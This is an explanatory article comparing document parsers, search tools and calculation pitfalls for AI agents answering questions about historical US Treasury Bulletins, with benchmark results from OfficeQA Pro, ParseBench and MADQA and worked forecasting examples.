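With ai_parse_document, Opus 4.6 scored 57.1% at $8.61 per question, GPT-5.4 scored 51.1% at $6.13, and Gemini scored 42.9% at $1.13. The 12-point lead over Docling amounts to 16 of the 133 questions. Agents also cost more to run on poorer text, probably because they kept searching for figures they could not find or understand. Spread over the 133 questions, parsing costs $1.34 per question with Databricks' product and about $20 with unstructured.io, and the cost per question would fall with each additional question.

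This comparison is the most direct evidence that the parser affects an agent's answers, but a vendor chose the documents, the competitors and their settings. Each parser ran in one configuration, and converting the outputs to plain text files may have favored some parsers over others.

The way questions were selected for Pro put Databricks' parser at a disadvantage. Selection depended on the failures of two agents that were working from this parser's output. If the parser garbled a figure, the agents were more likely to fail and the question was more likely to stay in. Docling and unstructured.io weren't disadvantaged in this way, so the real gap on Treasury documents could be larger than the one measured.

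### HTML or Markdown

In another experiment, Databricks kept its own parser and changed only the format of tables in the text files. One version used HTML. The other used Markdown and joined each column's levels of headings into one, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total" in the currency table. Markdown takes fewer tokens than HTML, and joining the headings preserves more of the table's structure than ordinary Markdown does.

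The 11 models performed similarly with HTML and Markdown. Their average score was 43.1% with HTML and 43.5% with Markdown, and the average cost per question was $4.35 with HTML and $4.59 with Markdown. *OfficeQA Pro* concludes that HTML is slightly better. Seven models did better with HTML, three did better with Markdown and one tied, but five of the seven were ahead by only one or two questions out of 133.

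Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest difference, scoring 46.6% with HTML and 55.6% with Markdown. Gemini 3 Flash also scored higher with Markdown, by 4.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 3.8 points higher with HTML. These may be real differences between models, or partly chance. Either way, format seems to matter much less than the choice of parser.

### ParseBench

Testing a parser through an agent is slow and costs several dollars per question. The alternative is to compare the parser's output directly with a correct reference version of the page. ParseBench, by Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex, does this with about 2,000 pages from insurance, finance, government and other documents. AI models drafted the reference versions, and people checked and corrected them. Gemini 3 Flash drafted those for text and charts, which could slightly raise that model's score wherever the reviewers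 missed a mistake.

ParseBench scores five abilities, and the overall score is their plain average:

- For tables, it compares both the grid of cells and the link between each value and its heading.
- For charts, it checks up to ten data points per chart. It normally allows an error of 1% where the chart does not state the values.
- For content faithfulness, it looks for missing, invented and misordered text.
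- For semantic formatting, it looks at formatting that carries meaning, such as a line through an old price or a raised footnote number.
- For visual grounding, the parser must find each element on the page, label it correctly and attach the right text.

The table score matters most for OfficeQA. One half of it treats each row as a record, in which every value has its column heading as a key. For a correct row and the parser's version of it,

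similarity = headings in both rows with equal values / headings in either row

This formula detects the error in the shifted currency table even though every digit is correct. The two versions have ten different headings between them and share six, but none of the six has the same value in both. Leaving aside the row label, the similarity is therefore 0/10, or zero. A measure that compared only the text would have given a nearly perfect score.

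The other half of the score comes from an older measure called GriTS, which compares the tables as grids. The GriTS score would drop much less, because only the headings have moved, so the average of the two could still be close to 50%. For some tables, such as those with headings both along the top and down the side, ParseBench uses GriTS alone, so a shift like this one might lower the score very little.

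Doulcet and colleagues, from the same company, found further faults in these measures. The table score dropped for 80% of the harmless changes they tried, such as extra HTML markup. When they introduced critical formatting errors, the formatting score fell by the required ten points in only 5% of cases. The page with the invented table of percentages got a content score of 98.6, the same as a faithful version.

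Their ParseBench-2 has 4,317 pages and adds a sixth ability, reading forms. For everything except visual grounding, the score for a page is

S = min(m, c)

Here m measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and c is a cap that falls with every error, more steeply for serious ones. A wrong total now lowers the score even on a page of otherwise correct prose. The page with the invented table now scores 58.7. The new measures match the company's list of serious and harmless errors much more closely than the old ones did, partly because Doulcet and colleagues tuned the new measures on the same test cases.

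The table below gives results from both versions, out of 100.

| System | Tables, ParseBench | Overall, ParseBench | Tables, ParseBench-2 | Overall, ParseBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse Agentic Plus | Not tested | Not tested | 94.6 | 90.1 |
| LlamaParse Agentic | 90.7 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| LlamaParse Cost Effective | 73.2 | 71.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 |
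| Reducto | 70.3 | 67.8 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| Databricks AI Parse | Not tested | Not tested | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 76.6 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 86.0 | 59.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Docling | 66.4 | 50.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The parsers' ranking on tables depends on the version of the benchmark. Azure's parser scored well above LlamaParse Cost Effective in April and well below it in November. The pages and the scoring changed between the two versions, and the products may have changed too.

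Claude Opus 5.5, a general model given a simple instruction to transcribe the page, scores within half a point of the best specialized parser on tables. But it costs 6.5 cents per page, so reading all 89,000 pages of the Treasury Bulletins would cost about $5,800, compared with about $360 for LlamaParse Cost Effective at 0.4 cents per page.

### Do page scores predict an agent's answers?

Databricks' parser was the best of three in OfficeQA Pro, but ParseBench-2 ranks it 11th of 19 document parsers overall and 17th on tables. These results are compatible because ParseBench-2 doesn't include the other two parsers, Docling and unstructured.io. Docling is the only parser in both the OfficeQA Pro comparison and the first ParseBench, so there is not enough overlap to calculate a correlation.

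The scores for each category may be more useful than the averages. On financial tables, Databricks' parser scored 90.0, less than four points behind the leading parser. On tables with complex headings, it scored 66.1 and the leader 90.3, and this larger gap matters for anyone with documents like the currency table. Its weak results for underlining and strikethrough lower its overall score but should hardly matter for Treasury figures.

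There are other reasons to expect page scores to predict an agent's accuracy only loosely. More than half of the table pages in the first ParseBench came from American insurance filings, which look very different from a 1940 bulletin. An agent can also recover from some errors by checking whether the parts add up to the total, or by finding the same figure in a later issue. A page score counts these errors even though an agent could repair them. On an exact-match question, an agent that relies on a misread cell gets no credit, even if the parser read the other 99 cells in a hundred correctly.

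LlamaIndex has not yet tested the link, as Doulcet and colleagues leave the effect on downstream applications to future work. Outside the two companies, *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) tests the link more directly by following financial questions from parsing to the final answer. It points out that misaligned tables can also make the search fail, so that the right passage never reaches the model. But it studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which software typically fetches passages and a model answers from them. An agent that can search again and reopen a file may be less sensitive to the parser, or sensitive in different ways.

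Databricks and LlamaIndex both have a commercial interest in the results of their tests. Databricks sells ai_parse_document, which won the comparison in *OfficeQA Pro*. LlamaIndex sells LlamaParse, which leads both versions of ParseBench, and its *Overview of Parse* promises accuracy "that generic OCR and PDF-to-text tools can't match". Both companies have published their data and evaluation code, so others can repeat the tests. But each company chose which documents to include and which errors to count, and Databricks did not include LlamaParse in its comparison.

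A good score on OfficeQA Pro does not seem to require either company's parser. *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* (Bozhinov) reports that Parsewise achieved the best result at the time on the full archive, using Gemini 3 Flash as the parser and Gemini 3.5 Flash for the reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash also beats Databricks' parser on tables in ParseBench-2, by 88.9 to 81.3, which is consistent with page scores having some predictive value. However, Parsewise's system differs from Databricks' test agent in much more than the parser, and Parsewise is also a vendor reporting on its own product.

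## How agents search thousands of pages

Even with perfectly parsed text, an agent working on the defense question has to find one table among about 900 files. It can use literal search, which matches exact strings of characters, or vector search, which finds passages similar in meaning to its query. The two methods have different weaknesses, and some systems combine them.

### Literal search

The standard tool for literal search is grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string. The command ls lists files, cat prints a whole file, and sed can print a range of lines. Coding agents such as Claude Code run these commands directly. Databricks built two tools with the same functions for the test agent in *OfficeQA Pro*. It also cut off any tool output after 25,000 characters so that a single search could not fill the model's context window.

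File names help to narrow the search. *Muted Distillation* (2026), a paper on agents that use fewer tokens, gives its OfficeQA agent this command as a model:

`grep -Rni -A 3 -B 3 "phrase" officeqa_corpus/treasury_bulletin_1954_*.txt`

The command searches only the 1954 issues, ignores capitalization, and prints each match with its line number and the three lines on either side.

The agent still has to guess the right search terms. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* measured how hard this is on MADQA by searching for words taken straight from the questions. Single words matched a median of about 4,000 pages per question, nearly all of them irrelevant. Pairs of neighboring words matched about 24 pages, of which 2.6% were relevant. Three-word phrases matched about one page but found only 51% of the evidence.

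Guessing the right search term is harder in an archive that covers two centuries. Databricks points out that in the records behind OfficeQA Pro V2, the same financial concept may change its name, unit and place in the tables. A search for "outlays" can miss a volume that uses "expenditures" instead, or one with a single OCR error in a heading.

A literal search can also miss numbers because of their formatting. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examines search in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat, in which more than 14,000 numbers contain commas. Searching for 48964.89 misses the figure because the report prints it as 48,964.89. An agent checking a number it has calculated will often type it without commas.

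Grep returns matches in file order, so a useful match may come after many irrelevant ones, as *GrepSeek* (2026) observes. If a phrase appears in hundreds of bulletins and the tool cuts off long output, the right line may never reach the model.

### Vector search

Vector search requires some preparation. The software cuts the text into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training gives this model the property that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent submits a query, the same model turns the query into a vector, and the software ranks the chunks by how close they are to it. With q for the query's vector and c for a chunk's, a common measure is

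similarity = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The agent receives the top k chunks, where k is a fixed number such as 8.

Embedding search can match a query about "military spending" to a table headed "national defense", and a misspelled word does less harm than in grep. But the Treasury printed many of the same tables month after month, and two issues of a table may differ only in the date and the digits. The embedding model compresses a table's text into one vector, and changing the month may barely change that vector, so the search can easily rank the wrong issue first.

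*Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) describes this problem in American companies' stock market filings, where standard wording and similar tables lead the software to confuse near-duplicates. The paper's system first selects documents, then searches for passages inside them. An agent searching the Treasury Bulletins can do much of the document selection using the dates in the file names.

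Cutting tables into chunks can also separate figures from their units and fiscal years. Tamang and colleagues measured this in the Gujarat report, where the line that states the unit is a median of 13 lines above the figure. Some tables are in lakh (100,000) and others in crore (10 million), so without that line an agent could misread a figure by a factor of 100. When the researchers cut the report into chunks of 2,000 characters, 18% of the chunks with figures had no unit and 46% had no fiscal year. They then wrote a program that copies headings into every chunk. This left only 0.3% without a unit, but 29% still had no year, because the report may state the year only once for a table that runs over many pages. Changing the chunk size made almost no difference to this.

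BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Like grep, it depends on the query using the same words as the relevant passages, but it puts the most promising passages first.

### One search from question to page

The simpler defense question requires only the total for calendar year 1940. The figure for December 1940 could not appear before the year ended, so the agent starts with the issues from 1941. A search for "national defense" in those files may return sentences, headings and rows from several tables. The agent has to recognize the series for monthly budget expenditures among them.

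The agent then opens the file at the match and reads upward until it finds the column headings and the unit. Reading a whole file would be wasteful. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) uses scanned Treasury volumes of up to 1,000 pages, and its instructions recommend finding the right pages through the contents or index, then reading a few at a time.

After opening the table in the January 1941 issue, the agent checks that the column is for national defense, that the rows are calendar months rather than fiscal-year totals, and that the amounts are in millions of dollars.

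The last step is to look for a later revision, because Databricks instructs its agents to use the most recent figure unless the question names a date or document. An agent may have to search bulletins published long after 1941. The February 1950 bulletin, for example, still lists monthly figures for 1940.

### What happens when the search tools change

Databricks compared four sets of search tools for *OfficeQA Pro*. The agent, its instructions and the parsed bulletins stayed the same, and three models answered the 133 Pro questions with each set:

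- File search offers the equivalents of grep, ls, cat and sed.
- Vector search uses chunks of 1,024 tokens, each of which overlaps the next by 128.
- Contextual vector search adds labels to each chunk where they are available, such as the bulletin's date, the page number and the titles of tables on the page.
- The combined set offers both file search and contextual vector search.

The table gives accuracy at exact match, with the average cost per question in parentheses.

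| Model | File search | Vector search | Contextual vector search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1% ($6.13) | 39.1% ($12.46) | 49.6% ($7.28) | 51.9% ($5.31) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% ($8.61) | 45.9% ($19.60) | 49.6% ($9.34) | 53.4% ($8.10) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.9% ($1.13) | 26.3% ($5.73) | 33.8% ($3.50) | 45.1% ($1.77) |
| Average | 50.4% ($5.29) | 37.1% ($12.60) | 44.3% ($6.71) | 50.1% ($5.06) |

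Plain vector search was 13 points less accurate than file search and cost more than twice as much. GPT-5.4 made 220 tool calls per question with vector search, compared with 105 with file search. Databricks saw agents struggle with chunks that came from the middle of a table and had lost their headings, a fault that Tamang and colleagues also measured. Labelling the chunks recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the problem was missing context.

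On average, the combined set was no more accurate than file search and only 4% cheaper, which is weak support for *OfficeQA Pro*'s conclusion that it gives the best balance of quality and cost. With the combined set, GPT-5.4 answered one more question correctly and Gemini three more, but Claude answered five fewer, and Gemini's cost rose by more than half. Databricks also tested just one embedding model and one chunk size, so vector search might have done better with more tuning.

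This comparison may also help explain why GPT-5.1 did much worse on the Pro questions when Databricks was building the benchmark than it did later with file search. Databricks gave its first GPT-5.1 agent OpenAI's vector store to search, while the Claude agent had grep.

Tests on other material also mostly favor literal search. Tamang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 51 questions about the Gujarat report. An agent with literal search and reading tools answered 58.8% correctly. The same agent with a vector search tool answered 27.5%, so the ability to search repeatedly was not enough to reach the higher score. A single vector search scored 15.7%, or 35.3% with the best settings. BM25 scored 51.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the literal search agent's score, at about a third of the cost.

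However, this test used a single document, and its designers were testing their own system. After an earlier version showed no significant differences, they added questions of types they acknowledge are difficult for vector search.

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions on a fixed collection of web documents. Replacing a vector search tool with command-line tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 69% to 80% and cut the total cost from $1,440 to $1,016. The command-line agent often did better even on questions where the vector search agent had found the right documents, mainly because it could search inside a document for a specific term and check the surrounding lines.

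Whether grep or vector search works better can depend on how the results reach the model. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. Grep beat vector search in all ten when the results went straight into the model's context. When the harness saved the results to a file that the model had to open, vector search won in five of the ten.

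Vector search and literal search can also work in sequence. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), vector search ranks the files and literal search then scans them in that order, so matches in the most relevant files come first. This addresses grep's ordering problem without giving up exact matching.

### Questions that need many documents

OfficeQA questions need about two bulletins on average, and many need only one. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the source bulletins for 100 of the questions. Of the first 31 questions, 25 have one source bulletin, five have two, and one has four.

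Suppose an agent gets the right figure from any one document with probability p. If success on each document is independent of success on the others, the chance of getting the right figures from all n documents is

P = pⁿ

If an agent succeeds on each document independently with probability p = 0.95, its chance of succeeding on all of them is 0.90 for two documents, about 0.70 for seven (roughly the average in Pro V2), and 0.29 for 24 (the maximum in Pro V2). To have a 90% chance with seven documents, it would need to succeed on 98.5% of individual documents. These figures don't account for errors in the calculation.

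The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification. One question in the list above draws on the March issues of 1985, 1986, 1987 and 1988. An agent that finds the right table in one issue can look for the same table in the other three, while an agent that chooses the wrong table will probably choose it all four times. Successes and failures therefore cluster, which makes complete success more likely than the formula gives for the same p. But p may be lower in a long series, because the Treasury may have renamed or moved the table partway through.

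Databricks reports that 62% of questions in Pro and 74% in V2 need four or more sources, but the Pro figure probably counts pages rather than bulletins. *OfficeQA Pro* defines a similar category by the number of distinct pages, and 62% of questions could not need four bulletins each if the average is about two. The number of documents needed per question has therefore grown more from Pro to V2 than these percentages suggest.

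### Planned search or trial and error

MADQA shows in more detail how agents search, because it records every query from both agents and people. Its 800 PDFs fall into 63 categories. For 8.3% of the questions, the evidence is on several pages of one document, and for 9.0% it is in more than one document. The test set has 500 questions, including 100 that none of the models tried beforehand could solve.

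In the main setup, an agent sends a query to a BM25 search engine and receives images of the five best-matching pages. It can then answer or search again, for up to ten rounds. People used the same search engine. A language model marked the answers, with a correction for its measured error rate.

| System | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents | Kuiper statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
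| People | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 60.1% | 74.0% | 52.6 |

Models scored higher when they could search repeatedly than when they used their providers' file search services. GPT-5 scored only 49.6% with OpenAI's service and gained more from repeated search than Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 78.6% with Google's service to 82.2%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more freedom, by letting it write code to go through the entire archive and call other models on parts of it, resulted in a score of 70.5%, ten points lower than with the simple search tool. This approach processed over 270 million tokens and cost $850.

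People and Gemini got the same overall score, but people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. People given the right pages scored 99.4%, so the questions were rarely too hard to read or understand.

The last column of the table measures how accuracy varies with effort. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the questions from the fewest search steps to the most. They then kept a running total of how far the agent was ahead of its own average:

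D_k = Σ (y_j − ȳ), summed over the first k questions

Here y_j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the agent's average accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of D minus the lowest, including its starting value of zero. If an agent gets the quick questions right and the long ones wrong, D climbs and then falls, which makes the statistic high. With 500 questions and 82% accuracy, chance alone would give a statistic of about 11. People's accuracy hardly depended on how many steps they took, while GPT-5 spent many of its steps on questions it then got wrong.

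*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes that the best agents match people's accuracy by using brute-force search to make up for weak planning. Its main evidence is that people answered about 50% of the questions correctly with their first query, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. People also changed strategy quickly after a failed search, while agents often retried with only small changes to the query.

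The gap between 50% and 12% is less clear evidence of poor planning than it appears. Gemini's first query found the right document about 70% of the time, close to the 80% for people. Much of the gap must therefore come from what Gemini did next, which could include both useful checking and wasted searches. Stronger agents also made bigger changes to their queries, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from more than 90% of failed first searches. This looks more like planning than random trial and error. The models date from 2025, so current ones may search differently.

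### Stopping too early and going in circles

An agent also has to decide when to stop searching. Databricks found that agents often accept the first plausible figure, even when their instructions warn against it. One question asks for the sum of US public debt held by government accounts at the end of fiscal years 2005 to 2009. An agent took the values from the June 2010 bulletin, but the September issue revised them. Its answer was off by $21 million, or 0.01%, which counts as wrong under exact-match scoring.

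An agent can have a hard time knowing when its search is complete, because an old bulletin does not show whether a later one revised its figures. If grep finds nothing in the later issues, there may be no revision, the Treasury may have renamed the table, or the parser may have garbled its heading. Vector search, by contrast, normally returns k chunks whether or not any of them is relevant.

According to *OfficeQA Pro*, forcing agents to check for revisions often led them to repeat searches until the results filled the context window. The agents then lost track of figures they had already confirmed, and fell back on approximations when they reached the step limit. Databricks' test agent keeps only its 30 most recent messages, so it can lose a figure from an early search before using it in the calculation.

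Weaker models may stop without answering. On MADQA, GPT-4.1 Nano returned no answer to 48% of the questions. It barely changed its queries from one search to the next, and when its first search missed the right document, later searches found it only 12% of the time.

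## Reconciling figures and computing the answer

An agent that has found the right tables and read them correctly may still have figures that can't be used together. One may cover a fiscal year and another a calendar year, or a later issue may have corrected one of them. Reconciliation means putting such figures on the same basis before calculating. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents on 94 questions from OfficeQA Pro and described the hard part as finding the right table, edition and definition, not the arithmetic.

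### Fiscal years and calendar years

The federal fiscal year ran from July to June until 1976. Since then it has run from October to September, so fiscal 1990 began in October 1989. To get from a modern fiscal-year total to a calendar-year total, an agent also needs figures for two quarters:

calendar year t = fiscal year t − (October to December of year t − 1) + (October to December of year t)

July through September 1976 belong to no fiscal year, so an agent that adds up fiscal-year totals across that gap leaves out the figures for those months.

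Databricks describes an agent that used fiscal-year values for eight of the years in a question about calendar years. The question gives the task of fitting a cubic polynomial (y = a + bt + ct² + dt³) to the 25 annual federal surpluses or deficits from 1989 to 2013, extending it to 2025, and finding the absolute difference between that forecast and the Treasury's own estimate. The agent's answer was off by $286.831 billion, or 31.6%, which implies a reference answer of about $908 billion.

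A fiscal year shares nine months with the calendar year of the same number, so the agent's inputs may not have been far off, but fitting a cubic magnifies such errors. If the value for 2013 is $1 billion too high, a cubic fitted to these 25 years makes the 2025 forecast about $4.5 billion too high, compared with $0.26 billion for a straight line. Databricks does not list the eight years, so it is unclear how much of the error came from this effect. The question also does not specify whether the Treasury's estimate is for calendar or fiscal 2025.

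Agents confuse periods even when they have no pages to parse. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave agents a structured database of company figures and asked for single values. The best agent answered 90.8% of 500 questions correctly, and 63% of its 46 errors came from confusing one period with another. This happens partly because companies name their fiscal years differently. A year ending in March 2024 may be fiscal 2023 at one company and fiscal 2024 at another. Claude's accuracy was 5.6 points lower for companies outside the US, which Kim and Huang attribute to mismatched fiscal periods. Among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, accuracy was higher for those outside the US.

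### Units and constant dollars

The March 1941 bulletin gives customs duties in thousands of dollars, and the March 1980 bulletin gives holdings of federal debt in millions. If an agent gets the unit wrong for a whole series, a sum or a slope is off by a factor of 1,000, but a percentage change is still right. If the agent misses a change of unit partway through the series, all three results are wrong, although a sudden thousandfold jump should be easy to notice.

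The answer needs the right unit too. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that one person in a test of human solvers answered 19.519 trillion when the question asked for millions. The expected answer was 19,519,306. The solver had also rounded, so the answer would have been $306 million short even after conversion to millions.

Adjusting for inflation also requires choosing a base year. When prices have risen, the difference between two years' spending is larger in the later year's dollars than in the earlier year's, by a factor equal to the ratio of the later price index to the earlier one. A question about a difference in "real dollars" therefore has no single answer unless it specifies the base year.

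*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common these mistakes are. Its agents had to calculate financial indicators, such as a company's ratio of liabilities to assets, from web data. In a sample of 300 failed attempts, the first error was a wrong time window in 10.2% of cases and a wrong unit conversion in 7.6%.

### Categories that look alike

Two lines in a table can have nearly the same name and measure different things. Human solvers on OfficeQA used the figure for total "Public Debt Securities" when the question was about total interest-bearing public debt. Similarly, a question in *TreasuryQA Bench* is about the balance of the unemployment trust fund without the railroad workers' account. The correct figure in the 1945 table is the subtotal, $6.68 billion, because the total, $7.32 billion, includes that account.

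Some questions need several sentences to define a category. Another TreasuryQA Bench question asks how much the appropriations for the State Department's "Foreign Intercourse" accounts changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. It excludes appropriations with no fixed year, appropriations from earlier years and balances brought forward, and it counts two-year appropriations in the year they begin. The solver has to apply these rules line by line over about a dozen pages.

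The correct sums are $8,768,393.16 and $8,741,552.24, a fall of $26,840.92. In seven of 30 attempts, agents came up $90,000 short on the first sum, for 1923, and reported a rise of $63,159.08. An error of only 1% in one sum reversed the direction of the change because the two sums are so close.

Databricks notes that the same concept may also appear at different levels of aggregation in different periods of the Pro V2 archive. To prevent confusion, the question with the Theta forecast specifies that each department's outlays must be added up from its Treasury Account Symbols, the codes that identify individual accounts. An agent that copies a department's printed total instead could get a different number.

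*NumTrace* (2026), an audit of financial agents, checks separately whether a reported value is correct and whether the agent has tied it to the right thing. Every agent passed the value check on at least 91.6% of claims in each type of filing. On 13F filings, in which large investment managers list their holdings, only 65% to 83% of claims passed the second check. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a wrong scale and some correct calculations that differ from the reference count as failures of the second check. Even when those calculations are left out, 54% to 72% of failing claims, depending on the agent, fail the second check.

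### Revised figures

Treasury figures often start as preliminary estimates. The September 2013 bulletin, for instance, gives liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue gives different values for the same months. This is why Databricks tells its agents to use the latest revision.

The agent that took its debt figures for fiscal 2005 to 2009 from the June 2010 bulletin instead of the September one broke this rule. Databricks gives the error as $21 million, or 0.01%, but these numbers are inconsistent, because $21 million is 0.01% of $210 billion and government accounts held trillions of dollars of debt in each of those years. The expected answer of 19,519,306 million mentioned above is about the right size for this question. If it is the answer to this question, the error was about 0.0001%, and the agent had at least the first five digits right.

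No check on plausibility would catch an error this small. The June values were official and probably added up correctly in their own table.

The rule about revisions can also be hard to apply. For the question on Medicare spending from fiscal 1990 to 1994, the solver must take each year's figure from the revised prior-year column of a later annual statement. Databricks lists the statements for 1990 to 1994 as the sources, which does not quite match the rule, because a revised figure for 1994 would be in the 1995 statement. Some questions don't have this problem. For example, when forecasting the Agriculture Department's outlays, the solver must ignore adjustments made after the year ended.

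Using the latest figure for every year may not produce a consistent series. If the Treasury redefines a category and restates only the previous year, the series has a break just before that restated year. A careful analyst would look for a note about the change, but the instruction to use the latest revision does not cover this case.

### Fitting a straight line

Many OfficeQA questions ask for a trend. Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points as small as possible. With values y at times t, and a bar for the mean, the slope b and intercept a are

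b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b t̄

The question on the Agriculture Department uses this method. It gives the years 1990 to 1998, with 1990 as year 0, and asks for the slope, the intercept and the forecast for 1999. As a shorter, made-up example, suppose spending is 502, 508, 515, 521 and 530 at times 0 to 4. The mean time is 2 and the mean value is 515.2. The numerator is 69 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 6.9. The intercept is 515.2 − 6.9 × 2 = 501.4, and the forecast for time 5 is 501.4 + 6.9 × 5 = 535.9.

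Databricks mentions a parsing error in which 508 became 608. Here is what that error does to this series:

| | Correct data | 508 misread as 608 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| Intercept | 501.4 | 541.4 |
| Forecast for time 5 | 535.9 | 525.9 |

The forecast is less than 2% off, but the fitted line now shows spending falling when it actually rose every year. Someone who saw only the forecast would think the analysis was nearly right.

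The forecast barely moves because of the misread value's position in the series. An OLS forecast is a weighted sum of the data, and for time 5 the five weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An extra 100 in the second value therefore lowers the forecast by 10. The same misreading in the last value (630 instead of 530) would raise it by 80, or 15%.

A near-correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were right. The Agriculture question also asks for the slope and intercept, which makes it much harder to get credit for a lucky forecast. An agent could also catch the error by comparing each point with the fitted line, since the largest gap is 1.1 with the correct data and 69.7 with the misread value.

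The intercept also depends on how the solver numbers the years. Counting from 1 instead of 0 would lower it from 501.4 to 494.5 but leave the slope and forecast unchanged. That is why the Agriculture question defines year 0, and why the question on income tax receipts for 1929 to 1942 specifies that the year must be "numeric, untransformed".

### The Theta method

The forecast for five federal bodies in Pro V2 takes more steps. The version of the Theta method in the question works as follows, where Y is the original series.

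1. Fit an OLS line to Y and extend it by one period. This is the first forecast.
2. Calculate 2Y − trend for every period, which doubles each value's distance from the line.
3. Smooth the new series, starting from its first value. Each smoothed value is α times the current value plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed value. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and the last smoothed value is the second forecast.
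4. Average the two forecasts.

The table shows these steps for the series 10, 12, 11, 15 with α = 0.5.

| Period | Y | Trend | 2Y − trend | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 11 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 10.35 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 13.125 |
| 5 (forecast) | | 15.5 | | 13.125 |

The average of 15.5 and 13.125 is 14.31. With α = 1, the smoothing gives earlier values no weight, so the second forecast is the last value, 15.9, and the average rises to 15.70.

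A solver would normally choose α by testing how well each weight would have predicted the series one step ahead. But there are several ways to measure this, and they lead to different answers:

| How the solver chooses α | α | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared errors | 0.22 | 13.55 |
| The same, but trying only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on | 0.2 | 13.48 |
| Smallest sum of absolute errors | 0 | 12.80 |

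All of these calculations are defensible and use the same data, but at most one can be correct under exact match. The question therefore has to specify how to choose the weight, not just the range it may come from.

The question in Databricks' V2 announcement does not name a criterion for choosing the weight α, though it specifies nearly everything else, including the starting value and the range from 0 to 1. Minimizing squared errors is the usual choice, and a solver could take the word "standard" in the question to mean that. All solvers may still get the same answer, because the best weight could be 1.0 under every common criterion, as can happen when a series climbs steadily. The question explicitly allows α = 1.0, which suggests that the reference solution uses this value.

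### Figures from outside the archive

Some questions need a price index, an exchange rate, the size of the economy or a population figure from the web. The name of the statistic rarely identifies one number, so the solver also has to choose the series and the edition of the data, called its vintage.

There are several price indices, and a yearly figure may be an annual average or the December value. The question about defense spending specifies the annual average of one index, without seasonal adjustment, from one named source. Using unadjusted values also makes it matter less which release the figure comes from, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculates its seasonally adjusted values every year but normally doesn't revise the unadjusted ones.

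Rounding in the published index limits how exact an adjusted figure can be. The unrounded value of an index published as 14.0 could be anywhere from 13.95 to 14.05, a range of 0.7%. A result in millions of dollars to two decimal places is far more precise than that, so it can match the reference answer only if the solver uses the same published values.

A year's exchange rate may be the average or the last value, and the average depends on which way the rate is quoted. Suppose a foreign coin is worth $1 for half the year and $2 for the other half. The average is $1.50 per coin, so 100 coins convert to $150. Averaging the number of coins per dollar instead (1 and 0.5) gives 0.75, and the same 100 coins convert to about $133.

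The Census Bureau publishes a population count for April of each census year and population estimates for July of every year, and it revises the estimates after the next census. Figures for the size of the economy also change as statisticians revise their methods. A reference answer that depends on one of these figures can go out of date even if the archive stays the same.

*OfficeQA Pro* reports that agents pick plausible but imprecise values from outside sources, for example when they look up price indices. Yang and colleagues found that macroeconomic indicators were the hardest of their three categories, with most models getting fewer than 30% of the final answers right. The suspected causes include differences in reporting frequency, geographic definition and seasonal adjustment.

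Adding web search raised scores only modestly in one of Databricks' tests, where models received the parsed oracle pages and had to answer in a single response. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 50.4% to 57.1%, GPT-5.4 from 62.4% to 65.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 53.4% to 56.4%. These are net gains of nine, four and four questions, although about 29 of the 133 questions need an outside value. The models may have recalled some of these values without searching, or found them and then failed at another step.

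### Rounding too early and choosing the wrong formula

When *OfficeQA Pro* gave agents the right pages in parsed form, most remaining errors came from imprecise final answers (for example, from rounding too early) or from wrong formulas on the harder statistical questions. This is compatible with Tank and Nama's findings because their agents had to find the pages themselves.

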